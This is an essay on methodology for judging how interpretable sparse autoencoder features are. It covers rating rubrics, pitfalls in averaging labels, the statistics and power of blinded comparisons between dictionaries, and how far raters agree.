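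Low scores are also hard to interpret. The first step is to give "an interpretation", and a feature that fits no single description will score badly on the steps that follow. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that ranking features by how easily people can explain their activations assumes monosemanticity. This is a stronger assumption than that networks store things as directions in superposition. If some of a network's real variables have no simple meaning in English, an SAE that finds them will get a lower score for doing so.

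*Limitations on the interpretability of learned features*, a post on the same forum, describes this worry from experience. Its author tried to replicate *Towards Monosemanticity* and at first blamed uninterpretable features on bad settings, a bug, or the method itself. The author later concluded that even an SAE that learned exactly the features the model represents might produce some that are much less interpretable than expected. A low score can come from either a bad dictionary or a feature that is hard to interpret, so it is risky to tune an SAE using only the rubric.

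### Scoring one activation at a time

Templeton and colleagues measured something narrower. Their rubric starts with a proposed description of a feature and asks how well it matches one snippet on which the feature fires:

- 0: The feature is completely irrelevant throughout the context, compared with ordinary internet text.
- 1: The feature is related to the context, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text.
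- 2: The feature is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the context near it.
- 3: The feature cleanly identifies the highlighted text.

Here "the feature" means the concept in the description. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, a snippet with the bridge's name highlighted gets a 3, and one about an unrelated recipe gets a 0.

Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, rather than people, apply the rubric to roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features, and checked some of the ratings by hand. They chose features that were straightforward to describe, so these results do not show what a typical feature looks like. They also applied the rubric to random features and to neurons in the previous layer, and found the features significantly more specific than the neurons.

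Each level of this scale has a description, unlike those in the 14-point rubric, which should make it easier for two raters to agree. But the levels still combine how closely the concept relates to the text with how near it is to the highlighted words. For a feature labeled "bridges", a 1 can mean that the snippet is clearly about bridges but the highlighting is in the wrong place, or that the highlighted word is only faintly connected with bridges.

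Scores on this rubric also depend entirely on the description. The rubric has no equivalent of Bricken and colleagues' step 6, so a broader description can raise the score without any change to the feature. For example, "landmarks and cities" would get more 3s than "the Golden Gate Bridge". A narrow description can lower the score. Templeton and colleagues found that their transit infrastructure feature, which fires on trains, tunnels and bridges, also fires weakly on repair instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. They see this as a generalisation of the main idea, but a rater given the description "transit infrastructure" could reasonably score it 0.

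The best part of the method is the researchers' plot of how often each score occurred at each level of activation. Strong activations got consistently high scores and weaker ones got lower scores. The criticism of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's weak activations relied on this plot, because a single average score per feature would not have shown how scores varied with activation.

The rubric doesn't cover what a feature does to the output. Templeton and colleagues tested this separately by fixing a feature at an artificially high value and reading what the model wrote. With the transit feature at five times its maximum activation, the model mentioned a bridge when it otherwise would not have. Because the tests are separate, a feature's sensible effects can't make up for its messy activations, as they did for the court feature in the table. But *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*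 points out that steering at several times the maximum shows what a feature does when it is extremely active and shows little about its weak activations.

### Simpler scales

Most of these details disappear when the rater gives only one answer for the whole feature. The four approaches compare like this:

| Scale | What it measures | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, with a stated rule | Whether the feature clears a threshold | How far above or below it the feature is |
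| Yes, Maybe or No, with a written explanation | Whether the rater found a reading, and what it was | Why the rater chose Maybe |
| 0 to 100 | The rater's overall impression | The reasons for it, and any shared meaning of the numbers |
| Specificity, 0 to 3 for each snippet | How well a description fits the places where a feature fires | Missed cases, effects on the output, and the quality of the description |

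Yes-or-no ratings are the easiest to report. A result such as "60% of the neurons passed" needs no further arithmetic, and a rule such as the 80% threshold in the SoLU study defines passing. But under that rule, a neuron whose pattern covers 79% of its strong firings gets the same "no" as one with no pattern. A method that improves every feature from 30% to 75% leaves the score at 0, while one that improves every feature from 79% to 81% raises it from 0 to 100%. A numerical threshold is also partly subjective, because raters have to decide what counts as a match before they can work out a percentage.

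A "Maybe" option covers at least two kinds of borderline case. The rater may see a clear pattern with too many exceptions, or may suspect a pattern but not know enough to be sure, for example because the text is in a language they can't read or a field they don't know. The label alone doesn't show whether the doubt comes from the feature or from the rater's lack of knowledge. The written explanation in the Gated SAE study helps because someone can later read it and test it on new examples.

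With a slider from 0 to 100, a rater can give two similar features 70 and 75, where a three-way choice would force a tie. This helps most when the same person rates both features. Unless the instructions define the numbers, they have no common meaning across raters, and one rater's 50 may be another's 70. Raters also tend to choose round numbers, so they may use only ten or so of the 101 points.

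None of the four scales suits every study. A yes-or-no rule is enough to show that features are more interpretable than neurons, because that gap is very large. It is a poor choice for comparing two similar SAEs, since most of the difference may be in ratings far from the threshold. The specificity rubric suits a researcher who already has a description of a feature and wants to know at what activation strength it stops being true.

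### Why averages of labels can mislead

The labels "No", "Maybe" and "Yes" are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distances between them. Averaging them as 0, 1 and 2, as in the Gated SAE paper, treats the step from "No" to "Maybe" as equal to the step from "Maybe" to "Yes". Nothing in the raters' answers supports this assumption, and it can change which dictionary scores higher.

Here are invented ratings of 100 features from each of two dictionaries:

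| | Yes | Maybe | No | Average with Maybe = 1 | Average with Maybe = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A | 50 | 10 | 40 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Dictionary B | 40 | 35 | 25 | 1.15 | 0.98 |

For the same ratings, dictionary B scores higher if "Maybe" is worth 1, dictionary A scores higher if it is worth 0.5, and the two tie if it is worth 0.8.

There is a simple way to tell when this matters. Let *m* be the value of "Maybe", somewhere between 0 and 2. Then:

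$$\text{average} = m \cdot P(\text{Yes or Maybe}) + (2 - m) \cdot P(\text{Yes})$$

A dictionary's mean score is a weighted sum of its share of "Yes" answers and its share of "Yes or Maybe" answers, and neither weight is negative. So if one dictionary has larger shares of both, it scores higher for every value of *m* between 0 and 2. Dictionary A has more "Yes" answers than dictionary B (50% against 40%), but B has more that are at least "Maybe" (75% against 60%), so which one scores higher depends on *m*. Reporting both shares would let readers check whether a ranking depends on the coding.

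Small differences in average ratings are hard to interpret because different shifts in the ratings can produce the same difference. For instance, the gated SAE features' lead of 0.13 points would arise if 13 in every 100 features moved from "No" to "Maybe", which would mean fewer uninterpretable features, or from "Maybe" to "Yes", which would mean more clearly interpretable ones.

Averages can also hide polysemanticity. On the 0 to 3 specificity scale, a feature averages 1.5 whether it gets 3 on half of its snippets and 0 on the rest, or 1 on half and 2 on the rest. In the first case the feature may have two unrelated meanings, while in the second it has one vague meaning or a slightly wrong description.

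Adding the steps of the 14-point rubric treats a point of confidence as equal to a point of fit, even before any ratings are averaged. The median that Bricken and colleagues report is safer than a mean because it uses only the order of the totals, but the totals still depend on that addition. A 0 to 100 scale has a similar problem. Its numbers are evenly spaced, but a rater who moves a feature from 20 to 30 may not have seen the same improvement as one who moves it from 80 to 90.

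Averages are still useful. They let researchers compare paired ratings from the same person, and a large enough gap will remain under any reasonable way of converting the answers to numbers. Researchers can check whether a gap depends on the conversion by recalculating the result with "Maybe" scored as 0.5 and then as 1.5, which takes a few minutes and requires no new ratings.

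## Blinded comparisons between dictionaries

Researchers who design a new kind of SAE usually want to know whether its features are as easy to interpret as those of an existing kind. The difference they are looking for is far smaller than the 12 points that separated features from neurons in Bricken and colleagues' study, so a small bias or a small sample can determine the result. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* describes its comparison in enough detail for readers to work out which differences it could have detected and which it would probably have missed.

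### What order, hidden labels and pairing control for

Random order protects the comparison against changes in the rater. People tire during a long session, and they also get better at spotting patterns. If a rater judged every standard feature before lunch and every gated one after it, the measured difference between the SAEs would partly reflect these changes. A random order spreads them over both SAEs.

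Blinding, which keeps raters from favouring the new SAE, works only if nothing else on the page gives a feature's origin away.

Pairing controls for factors other than the SAE that affect a label. The team used three sites in each model: the output of a layer's attention, the output of its feed-forward network (MLP), and the residual stream, which is the running total that layers add to. They studied five layers of Pythia-2.8B, giving 15 combinations of site and layer. Each of five raters judged one gated and one standard feature for every combination, for 75 pairs. They studied four layers of Gemma-7B, giving 12 combinations. Six of the seven Gemma-7B raters judged one pair per combination and the other judged two, for 96 pairs. The total was 171 pairs, or 342 features.

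Suppose a strict rater gives the standard feature a "No" and the gated one a "Maybe", while a lenient rater gives them "Maybe" and "Yes". If we ignored who gave each rating, the difference would look uncertain because both features received a "Maybe", even though each rater scored the gated feature one step higher. Pairing the ratings by rater doesn't change the average difference, because every rater judged equal numbers of features from both SAEs, but it makes the estimate less noisy.

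The team's own tests show which factors were worth pairing on. Each p-value below is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real difference. Labels varied between layers in Gemma (p = .003) but not detectably in Pythia (p = .57). They also varied between raters (p = .01), partly because different raters saw different mixes of the two models. The three sites received very similar labels (p = .92).

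Pairing has limited benefit here because the two features in a pair are unrelated. A rater might compare a gated feature that fires on legal citations with a standard one that fires on commas, so the difference in ratings depends partly on which features were sampled. The team's list of pairing factors also omits sparsity, the average number of features active at once, which could affect interpretability.

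### The Wilcoxon-Pratt test in steps

With the labels coded from 0 to 2 as before, the team ran a one-sided paired Wilcoxon-Pratt signed-rank test. It works like this:

1. Subtract the standard feature's label from the gated feature's label in each pair. The result is between −2 and +2.
2. Ignore the signs and rank the differences from smallest to largest. Tied differences share the average of their ranks.
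3. Drop the pairs with a difference of zero, but leave the other ranks as they are.
4. Add up the ranks of the pairs where the gated feature won, and separately those where it lost.
5. Work out how often the gated total would be at least this large if every remaining pair were equally likely to go either way.

Here are ten invented pairs:

| Difference | Pairs | Rank of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | dropped (ranks 1 to 4) |
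| +1 | 3 | 6.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 6.5 |
| +2 | 2 | 9.5 |

The gated features' total is 38.5 (3 × 6.5 + 2 × 9.5) and the standard features' total is 6.5. Six pairs remain after step 3, so there are 64 possible patterns of wins and losses. Five of them are at least this favourable to the gated SAE. It wins every pair in one of these, and loses a single one-step pair in each of the other four. The p-value is 5/64, or about .08.

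Pratt contributed step 3. Wilcoxon's original version drops the zeros before ranking, which in this example would make a two-step difference count 2.2 times as much as a one-step difference, instead of about 1.5 times. The choice matters because many zeros are likely with only three labels.

Even with ranks, the p-value can depend on how a "Maybe" is valued. Step 2 gives a move from "No" to "Maybe" the same rank as a move from "Maybe" to "Yes" because the coding makes both equal to 1. If "Maybe" were worth 0.5, the two moves would get different ranks.

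For the real data, the test gave p = .060. If gated features were no more interpretable than standard ones, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 6% of the time, slightly above the conventional 5% limit. The average difference was 0.13, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26. The team calculated the interval with a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed pairs, with repeats allowed, and recording how much the average changed.

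The separate estimates for the two models were almost the same. The interval was −0.07 to 0.33 for Pythia (p = .15) and −0.04 to 0.29 for Gemma (p = .13). These p-values are higher than the combined one because each is based on about half the data.

### What 171 pairs could detect

The chance that a study detects a real difference of a given size is its statistical power. Researchers often aim for 80%. The interval contains enough information to estimate the power of the Gated SAE study, if the averages follow a bell curve:

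- A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the average. It extends 0.13 here, so the standard error is 0.13 / 1.645 = 0.079.
- The standard error is the spread of the individual differences divided by the square root of the number of pairs. The spread is therefore 0.079 × √171, or about 1.03 points.
- To have an 80% chance of passing a one-sided 5% test, the true difference must be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors.

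The number of pairs needed to detect a true difference δ, with a spread of *s*, is then:

$$n = \left(\frac{2.487 \, s}{\delta}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{2.487 \times 1.03}{0.13}\right)^2 \approx 390$$

So the study had fewer than half the pairs it needed to detect a difference of 0.13 reliably. The same arithmetic for other differences gives:

| True lead of gated features | Chance of detecting it with 171 pairs | Pairs needed for an 80% chance |
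|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16% | 2,640 |
| 0.13 | 50% | 390 |
| 0.20 | 81% | 165 |
| 0.26 | 95% | 98 |

Any result that lands right on the threshold gives about 50% if one assumes that the observed difference is the true one, so the 50% in the second row is not an independent finding. The third row is more useful because it does not depend on what the study observed. With 171 pairs, the study could reliably detect only a lead of about 0.2, equivalent to 20 features in every 100 moving up one label. These figures are approximate because the team used a rank test and the calculation uses averages.

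If annotators spent one to two minutes on each feature, as they did on each neuron in the SoLU study, rating the 780 features in a study with 390 pairs would take only 13 to 26 hours.

The team also split the results by site, with 57 pairs for each. The gated features led by 0.40 on MLP outputs (p = .003, interval 0.18 to 0.63) and by 0.05 on attention outputs, but trailed by 0.07 on the residual stream, so almost all of the overall lead came from MLP outputs. Correcting for the three sites raises the p-value for MLP outputs to about .009, but correcting for all 24 p-values about the ratings in the paper and its appendix would raise it to about .07. A new study of MLP outputs alone could settle whether that lead is real. It would need only about 41 pairs if the true lead is 0.40, or about 200 if it is 0.18.

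### "No difference found" and "equivalent"

A p-value above .05 does not show that two SAEs are equally interpretable, because a study with only ten pairs would usually produce such a p-value even if gated features had a true lead of 0.26.

Researchers who want to show equivalence have to decide beforehand how large a difference they would ignore, because the same data can pass or fail depending on that margin. They can claim equivalence if the whole 90% interval lies within it. The Gated SAE interval ends at 0.26, so the result passes with a margin of 0.3 points in either direction but fails with a margin of 0.2.

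The team's wording fits their evidence well. They say they cannot definitively call the gated features more interpretable, but that the features are "at least comparable". The lower end of the interval is about zero, so gated features are unlikely to be noticeably less interpretable, but they could be equally interpretable or moderately more so. Showing that they are probably not worse is enough here, because the team's main result is that the new SAE reconstructs activations more accurately.

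Noisy ratings make it easier to conclude that two dictionaries are similar. If raters guessed at random on 30% of the features, a true lead of 0.13 would shrink to about 0.09, and detecting it would take roughly 800 pairs instead of 390. Careless ratings therefore favor a team that hopes to find no difference. The best protection is to mix in some items that a careful rater should reject, such as neurons or features from a network with shuffled weights.

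### JumpReLU: 405 ratings across 81 SAEs

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design to compare a third architecture, the JumpReLU SAE, with gated and TopK SAEs. A JumpReLU SAE gives each feature its own threshold and sets any activation below it to zero. The SAEs were all trained on Gemma 2 9B, with about 131,000 features per SAE.

The later study compared SAEs of three architectures at three sites and three layers. For each combination, it used the SAEs whose average number of active features was closest to 20, 75 and 150, for a total of 81 SAEs. This accounts for sparsity, which the earlier study's pairing had left out. Five raters each judged one feature from every SAE in random order, giving 405 ratings, or 135 per architecture. Raters saw examples from the whole range of activation and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether the feature was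 mostly monosemantic, adding a short explanation where they could.

All three architectures got similar ratings, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that JumpReLU features are about as interpretable as the others. The sample is too small to rule out quite large differences. If raters would say "Yes" to 50% of one architecture's features and 60% of another's, comparing 135 ratings of each would detect the difference only about 38% of the time. The gap would have to be about 17 percentage points to have an 80% chance of being detected. A paired analysis could detect smaller gaps, since each rater judged all three architectures under matched conditions, but the paper's intervals treat the ratings as independent.

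The same paper contains an automated comparison with a much larger sample. Google's Gemini Flash wrote explanations for 1,000 features from each of 154 SAEs, then used them to predict the features' activations. This time the researchers found a "small but notable improvement" in the average score from gated to JumpReLU SAEs. Both results could be right, since the automated score and the human question measure different things. They would also fit a small difference between the architectures that 405 human ratings are too few to show.

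Ratings of five features provide very little information about an individual SAE with 131,000, so the design can only compare architectures, by pooling ratings from 27 SAEs of each kind.

### Transcoders: a tie that hides a difference

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) compared SAEs with transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. An SAE reconstructs its input activations, while a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a few active features at a time. Transcoders make it easier to trace how features in one layer affect those in the next.

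The researchers took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both at layer 15 of the language model Pythia-410M. They trained the SAE on the MLP's inputs so that both sets of features read from the same activations. They shuffled the 100 features together, looked at the strongest activating examples for each, and recorded whether there seemed to be an interpretable pattern. They checked which dictionary each feature came from only after judging all of them.

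| Judgement | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Maybe | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretable, but "context-free" | 6 | 16 |

Dunefsky and colleagues concluded that transcoder features are approximately as interpretable as SAE features. The difference between 41 and 38 is 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +22, so the data are consistent with a modest advantage for either type of feature.

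The last row, a subset of the first, shows a clearer difference. It counts "context-free" features, which appeared to fire on a single token whatever the surrounding text. The SAE had 16 of these and the transcoder 6, a gap that would arise by chance only once or twice in 100 such comparisons. Without them, the transcoder has 35 interpretable features and the SAE 22. Context-free features are very easy to label, so they count as interpretable on a yes-or-no scale. But many features of Bricken and colleagues' shuffled network also fired on just one token, so being able to label such features is weak evidence that a dictionary has captured anything the model computes. This was a secondary count in a small sample, so it needs repeating on new features.

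The raters saw only the strongest activations, so the study can't show whether transcoder features are also cleaner at weak ones.

### How a page gives its source away

Blinding can fail because of how a study is run. In the Gated SAE study, a debugging problem revealed to raters which features came from Gemma's attention layers. This was fairly harmless because it didn't reveal whether a feature was gated or standard, but it could have affected comparisons between sites if raters expected attention features to be harder to interpret.

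A more serious leak comes from the dashboard itself. A standard SAE has no threshold above zero, so even a slightly positive input counts as an activation. The Gated SAE team mention that standard SAEs tend to have many features with low activations for this reason, which would appear on a histogram as a tall bar near zero. A gated SAE ignores inputs that don't pass its gate, which can leave a gap between zero and the weakest activation. A rater who has worked with both kinds could learn to tell them apart without seeing a label.

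This leak would probably matter less in the JumpReLU study, since all three of its architectures cut off weak activations in some way. A trained gated SAE of the usual design is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE.

A feature's activation density, or how often it fires, is another clue to which dictionary it came from. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs have more features that fire on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs do. But these features make up less than 0.06% of each dictionary, so a random sample of 135 features would usually contain none. Smaller differences in density that affect most features would be a bigger concern.

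Removing the histogram would hide some of these clues, but it would also remove evidence. A page that samples the whole range of activations has to show the weak ones, and if more of these are irrelevant in one SAE, raters should mark it down. Blinding can't hide this difference because it is part of what raters are judging. Details that are irrelevant to the question can still be hidden, for example by rescaling every feature's activations to the same maximum.

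If raters recognised the gated features and favoured them, the true lead would be smaller than 0.13, and the claim that gated features are no worse would be weaker. Researchers could check for this by asking raters, after they rate each feature, to guess which dictionary it came from. If they guess right about half the time, the blinding worked.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later blinded comparisons have mostly used small samples, and language models have replaced the human raters in some of them.

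*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) compared a TopK SAE with a variant called ASI, which has the same architecture. The researchers rated 100 randomly sampled features blind, from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern with no exceptions). They found no statistically significant difference and concluded that the risk of making features worse "remains low". This may be right, since there was little reason to expect ASI to harm the features, but the ratings add only modest support. Even with 100 features from each SAE, the study would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

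*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* sampled 25 features from each of three SAEs and spread each sample evenly over the quartiles of firing rate, so that no SAE was represented mainly by its rarest or most frequent features. This should reduce the density leak but may not eliminate it. The paper appears to have calculated the quartiles separately for each SAE, in which case the most frequent quarter of one could still fire far more often than the most frequent quarter of another.

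The language models that judged the dashboards gave a concept label to all 25 features of the standard SAE, 24 of the moderately compressed version's and 21 of the most compressed version's. The researchers call the moderate version statistically indistinguishable from the standard one, but with 25 features each, a comparison would miss most differences smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations.

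In other recent work, people check an automated score instead of comparing dictionaries themselves. *C²R* used GPT-5-mini to judge 128 features from each SAE, and human annotators tested only whether the model's judgements were reliable. In *From Input to Output*, two annotators rated 40 features as pass or fail, and one agreed with the system on 38 of them and the other on 37. The system's scores were hidden so that the annotators could not copy them, which is a different purpose from hiding which dictionary a feature came from.

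Vision researchers have run larger comparisons between models. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes one in which Zimmermann and colleagues collected human judgements on 80 features from each of nine vision and vision-language models. They concluded that more capable models are not necessarily more interpretable. A later automated version of the comparison attributed most of the differences between models to a small group of very uninterpretable units. Samples of 80 measure such a group poorly. If 2% of one model's units and 5% of another's were uninterpretable, the samples would contain about two and four of them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

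### A pilot with pictures

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a blinded pilot comparing three ways of generating images to show what a visual feature responds to. All the features came from a single transcoder trained on the vision model DINOv3, so the pilot did not compare dictionaries. It allowed better pairing than a comparison between dictionaries would, because raters could judge the same feature under all three methods, so chance in which features were picked affected every method equally.

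MACO adjusts an image directly until it activates the feature strongly. DiffExplainer searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce such images. EnergyDPS, the researchers' own method, steers an image generator using the feature's activation without going through text. For each of 100 randomly chosen features with high activations, raters saw a grid of four images from one method, with no method name or feature number. They described the concept that the images shared and rated it from 1 (not really visible) to 4 (very clear). Four people and two AI models took part:

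| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Human 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Human 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Human 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters gave EnergyDPS the highest average score. Its descriptions also varied least between raters, as measured by their similarity in meaning. The order of the other two methods is less certain. Four raters preferred MACO and two preferred DiffExplainer. In their main results, Zhou and colleagues report human averages of 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, but simple averages of the four human scores above are 2.02 and 1.79, which reverses the order. This may be because the raters did not all score the same number of grids.

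Human 3 gave MACO an average of 1.02, much lower than Human 1's 2.77. If Human 3 rated all 100 grids, at most two scored above 1. Human 3 may have found the images unreadable, but anyone who rated a few dozen grids could also have learned to recognise the methods by their style. Images made by direct optimisation often have visible high-frequency artefacts, while EnergyDPS images look more like photographs. The rubric may have added to the effect by rewarding "visually informative images", which could favour realistic pictures even when the shared concept is no clearer.

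## Who the raters are and how far they agree

In the picture pilot, people gave the same method very different scores. A score depends on the rater as well as the feature, so it matters who the raters were and whether a second person would give the same score. Researchers usually report a little about the raters and much less about how far they agreed.

### Authors, colleagues, campus recruits and crowds

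Authors are the cheapest raters and often the most practised, since they know what dashboards look like and need no training. They also have a stake in the result, and blinding only partly controls the bias this can cause. Readers can easily miss that the raters were authors. *From Input to Output* describes its two annotators in the main text as researchers with experience in SAE interpretability, and identifies them as two of the paper's authors in an appendix note on ethics.

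Colleagues from the same field have less at stake in a method than its authors do. They can spot a feature that fires on the start of a document or on closing brackets, which a newcomer might take for noise. But they often share the authors' expectation that features have meanings. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* does not identify its raters, but it thanks a colleague for "help with feature labelling", so at least some of them were probably the authors' colleagues.

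People from outside the field don't have this expectation, but they may lack the background to read the examples. *C²R* recruited three annotators at a university and paid them the standard campus rate. All three had high-school-level English, and each made 450 predictions about when features would fire, about 15 per feature. Someone with that level of English could easily miss the pattern in a feature that fires on contract law.

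Researchers can recruit many paid crowdworkers through online marketplaces, so they can collect several opinions on each feature. But they have to write simpler instructions and screen out careless workers. A study that mentions "crowdworkers" may not have used this kind of worker. *Sparse Feature Circuits*, discussed below, is an example.

The choice of raters can change scores considerably. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, built a chat system that answers questions about the parts of neural networks. Fifteen people rated its answers about two image networks, one that reconstructs faces and one that classifies photographs, from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, such as correctness and usefulness. Beginners gave an average of 4.17 for the face network and 4.40 for the classifier, while experts gave 3.76 and 3.75.

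Those gaps are 10% and 16% of the distance from 1 to 5. The gated SAE features led by 0.13, which is less than 7% of the distance from "No" to "Yes". If beginners had rated one dictionary and experts the other, the difference between the raters could have outweighed the difference between the dictionaries. Pairing the ratings by rater prevents this within a study, but not when a reader compares scores from two papers with different raters.

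### Crowdworkers from a Slack channel

*Sparse Feature Circuits* trained SAEs on a small language model, Pythia-70M, and looked for the features with the largest effect on two behaviours. The first was choosing a verb to match its subject across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like does", and the second was classifying short biographies by profession. People then rated random features and neurons, along with the 30 features and 30 neurons that had the largest effect on each task.

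For each one, raters wrote a description and gave two scores from 0 to 100, for interpretability and for semantic complexity. The average interpretability scores were:

| How the researchers chose the units | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Largest effect on subject–verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Largest effect on classifying professions | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Features scored higher than neurons in every row. The features that mattered most to a task also scored 10 to 29 points above random features, while the most influential neurons scored about the same as random neurons.

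These "crowdworkers" came from the Slack channel of ARENA, a training programme in AI safety. The researchers describe its members as machine learning researchers interested in AI alignment and safety. They concede that recruiting there "certainly influenced" the results and expect that a random sample of people would have varied more. They do not say how many people took part, how many rated each unit, or how far the raters agreed. They call the gap between features and neurons significant, but the table gives only averages, without confidence intervals or significance tests.

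They also don't say whether the page hid which units were neurons. Hiding the labels might not have helped much with these raters, because a machine learning researcher could often tell neurons from SAE features and would know which were supposed to look cleaner. For example, one neuron in the paper's appendix has positive activations on tokens that start with capital letters and negative ones on many other tokens, whereas an SAE feature is usually inactive on nearly all tokens. Bias from recognizing the neurons is unlikely to explain a gap of 45 points, but it could account for part of the 20-point gap between random features and random neurons.

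The researchers also noticed that annotators often labelled features by theme, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns such as "plural nouns". Suppose a feature fires only on plural nouns, including "senators", "taxes" and "votes" in one article and "chairs" in another. A rater looking for a theme would write "politics", count "chairs" as an exception and give the feature too low a score.

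This habit may explain some of the 19-point gap between the two sets of influential features. The verb task relies on grammatical features, which detect plural subjects, the start of relative clauses and verb forms. Many of the features for classifying professions respond to gendered pronouns, names or words about nursing, which are easy to recognise as themes. The researchers suggest testing different instructions, which would show how much of the gap comes from the raters.

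Raters from the same community are likely to make the same mistakes. If they all label a feature "politics" when it actually responds to plural nouns, they agree perfectly and are all wrong. High agreement shows that a score depends little on which rater gave it, but the raters' shared interpretation can still be wrong.

### Four measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of features to which two raters give the same answer. It can be high just because both raters give nearly every feature the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

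$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each rater gave answers at random but in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Here are two invented dictionaries, with 100 features each and the same percent agreement:

| | Both "Yes" | Only A "Yes" | Only B "Yes" | Both "No" | Percent agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
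|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly clean dictionary | 90 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 92% | 88.7% | .29 |
| Mixed dictionary | 46 | 4 | 4 | 46 | 92% | 50% | .84 |

For the clean dictionary, each rater says "Yes" to 94 features. By chance, both would say "Yes" to 88.4% of features (0.94 × 0.94) and "No" to 0.4% (0.06 × 0.06), for a total of 88.7% after rounding. The raters could exceed chance agreement by at most 11.3 points, and they exceed it by 3.3, or 29% of the maximum. For the mixed dictionary, they exceed it by 42 of a possible 50 points.

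The raters of the clean dictionary disagreed on eight features, the same number as the other raters, so their lower kappa does not show that they were more careless. They agreed on only two of the ten features that at least one of them rated "No". Their ratings are good evidence that most of the dictionary is interpretable, but poor evidence about which features are not. Researchers can avoid confusion by publishing kappa with the four counts it is calculated from.

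Percent agreement can also overstate how closely people and language models agree. The C²R annotators and a language model matched 97.3% of the time, but the scores calculated from their two sets of predictions had a correlation of only .74.

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. This suits unordered categories, but on a scale of "Yes", "Maybe" and "No", a "Yes" against a "No" is worse than a "Yes" against a "Maybe". Weighted kappa takes the distance into account. The most common version uses the squared gap between the two scores, so a gap of two steps counts four times as much as a gap of one:

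$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap observed}}{\text{average squared gap expected by chance}}$$

Suppose two raters each answer "Yes" to 40 features, "Maybe" to 30 and "No" to 30. They give the same answer to 64 features, answers one step apart to 32, and opposite answers to 4. Ordinary kappa is .45. Weighted kappa is .65, because most of the disagreements are small.

For numerical scores, and for more than two raters, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). In the version that matters here, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things people rate:

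$$\text{ICC} = \frac{V_\text{features}}{V_\text{features} + V_\text{raters} + V_\text{noise}}$$

*V*<sub>features</sub> is the variance between features, *V*<sub>raters</sub> is the variance due to some raters being stricter than others, and *V*<sub>noise</sub> is the remaining variance, including the effects of mood and misreading. With two raters, weighted kappa with squared gaps nearly equals this ICC, so the two can be compared directly.

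### Two authors who mostly agreed

Two 2026 studies report detailed agreement figures, but the two sets of figures differ greatly. In both studies, people rated machine-written explanations instead of working out a feature's meaning from a dashboard.

The two annotators in From Input to Output judged a system's accounts of 40 features. Each account described how the input that makes a feature fire connects to the output the feature promotes. For example, a feature might fire on words about cats and promote "cute" and "lovely". The annotators rated each account's plausibility from 1 to 5. They also labeled the connection "Equivalent" if the input and output expressed the same concept, "Shift" if they expressed different concepts with an understandable link, and "Break" if there was no coherent link.

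The annotators' plausibility ratings had a weighted kappa of .841 and were within one point for 37 of the 40 features. When the researchers counted a rating of 4 or 5 as a pass, the annotators agreed on whether 37 of the 40 features passed, with an unweighted kappa of .826. They agreed on the label for only 28 features (70%), with a kappa of .576.

Near misses between labels get no credit, but that can't be the whole explanation, since near misses in the pass decisions got none either. The line between "Equivalent" and "Shift" is also hard to draw. If a feature fires on "nurse" and promotes "hospital", one person may see a single medical concept and another may see two linked ones.

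The annotators also used the three labels in different proportions. Agreement of 70% and a kappa of .576 imply chance agreement of about 29%, but two people who used three labels in the same proportions would agree by chance at least a third of the time. So some of the disagreement came from one annotator favouring a label that the other used less often, and clearer definitions might fix that.

This matters for one of the paper's main findings. The researchers had a language model assign the same three labels to a larger set of features, and reported that 70.7% of the features with reliable descriptions at both ends were not "Equivalent". That percentage would probably change if someone else decided which features count as "Equivalent".

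The researchers call the agreement on labels "substantial", but the kappa of .576 is only "moderate" by the often-used benchmarks that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. With 40 features, neither kappa is precise. The approximate 95% intervals are .38 to .78 for the labels and .64 to 1 for the pass decisions.

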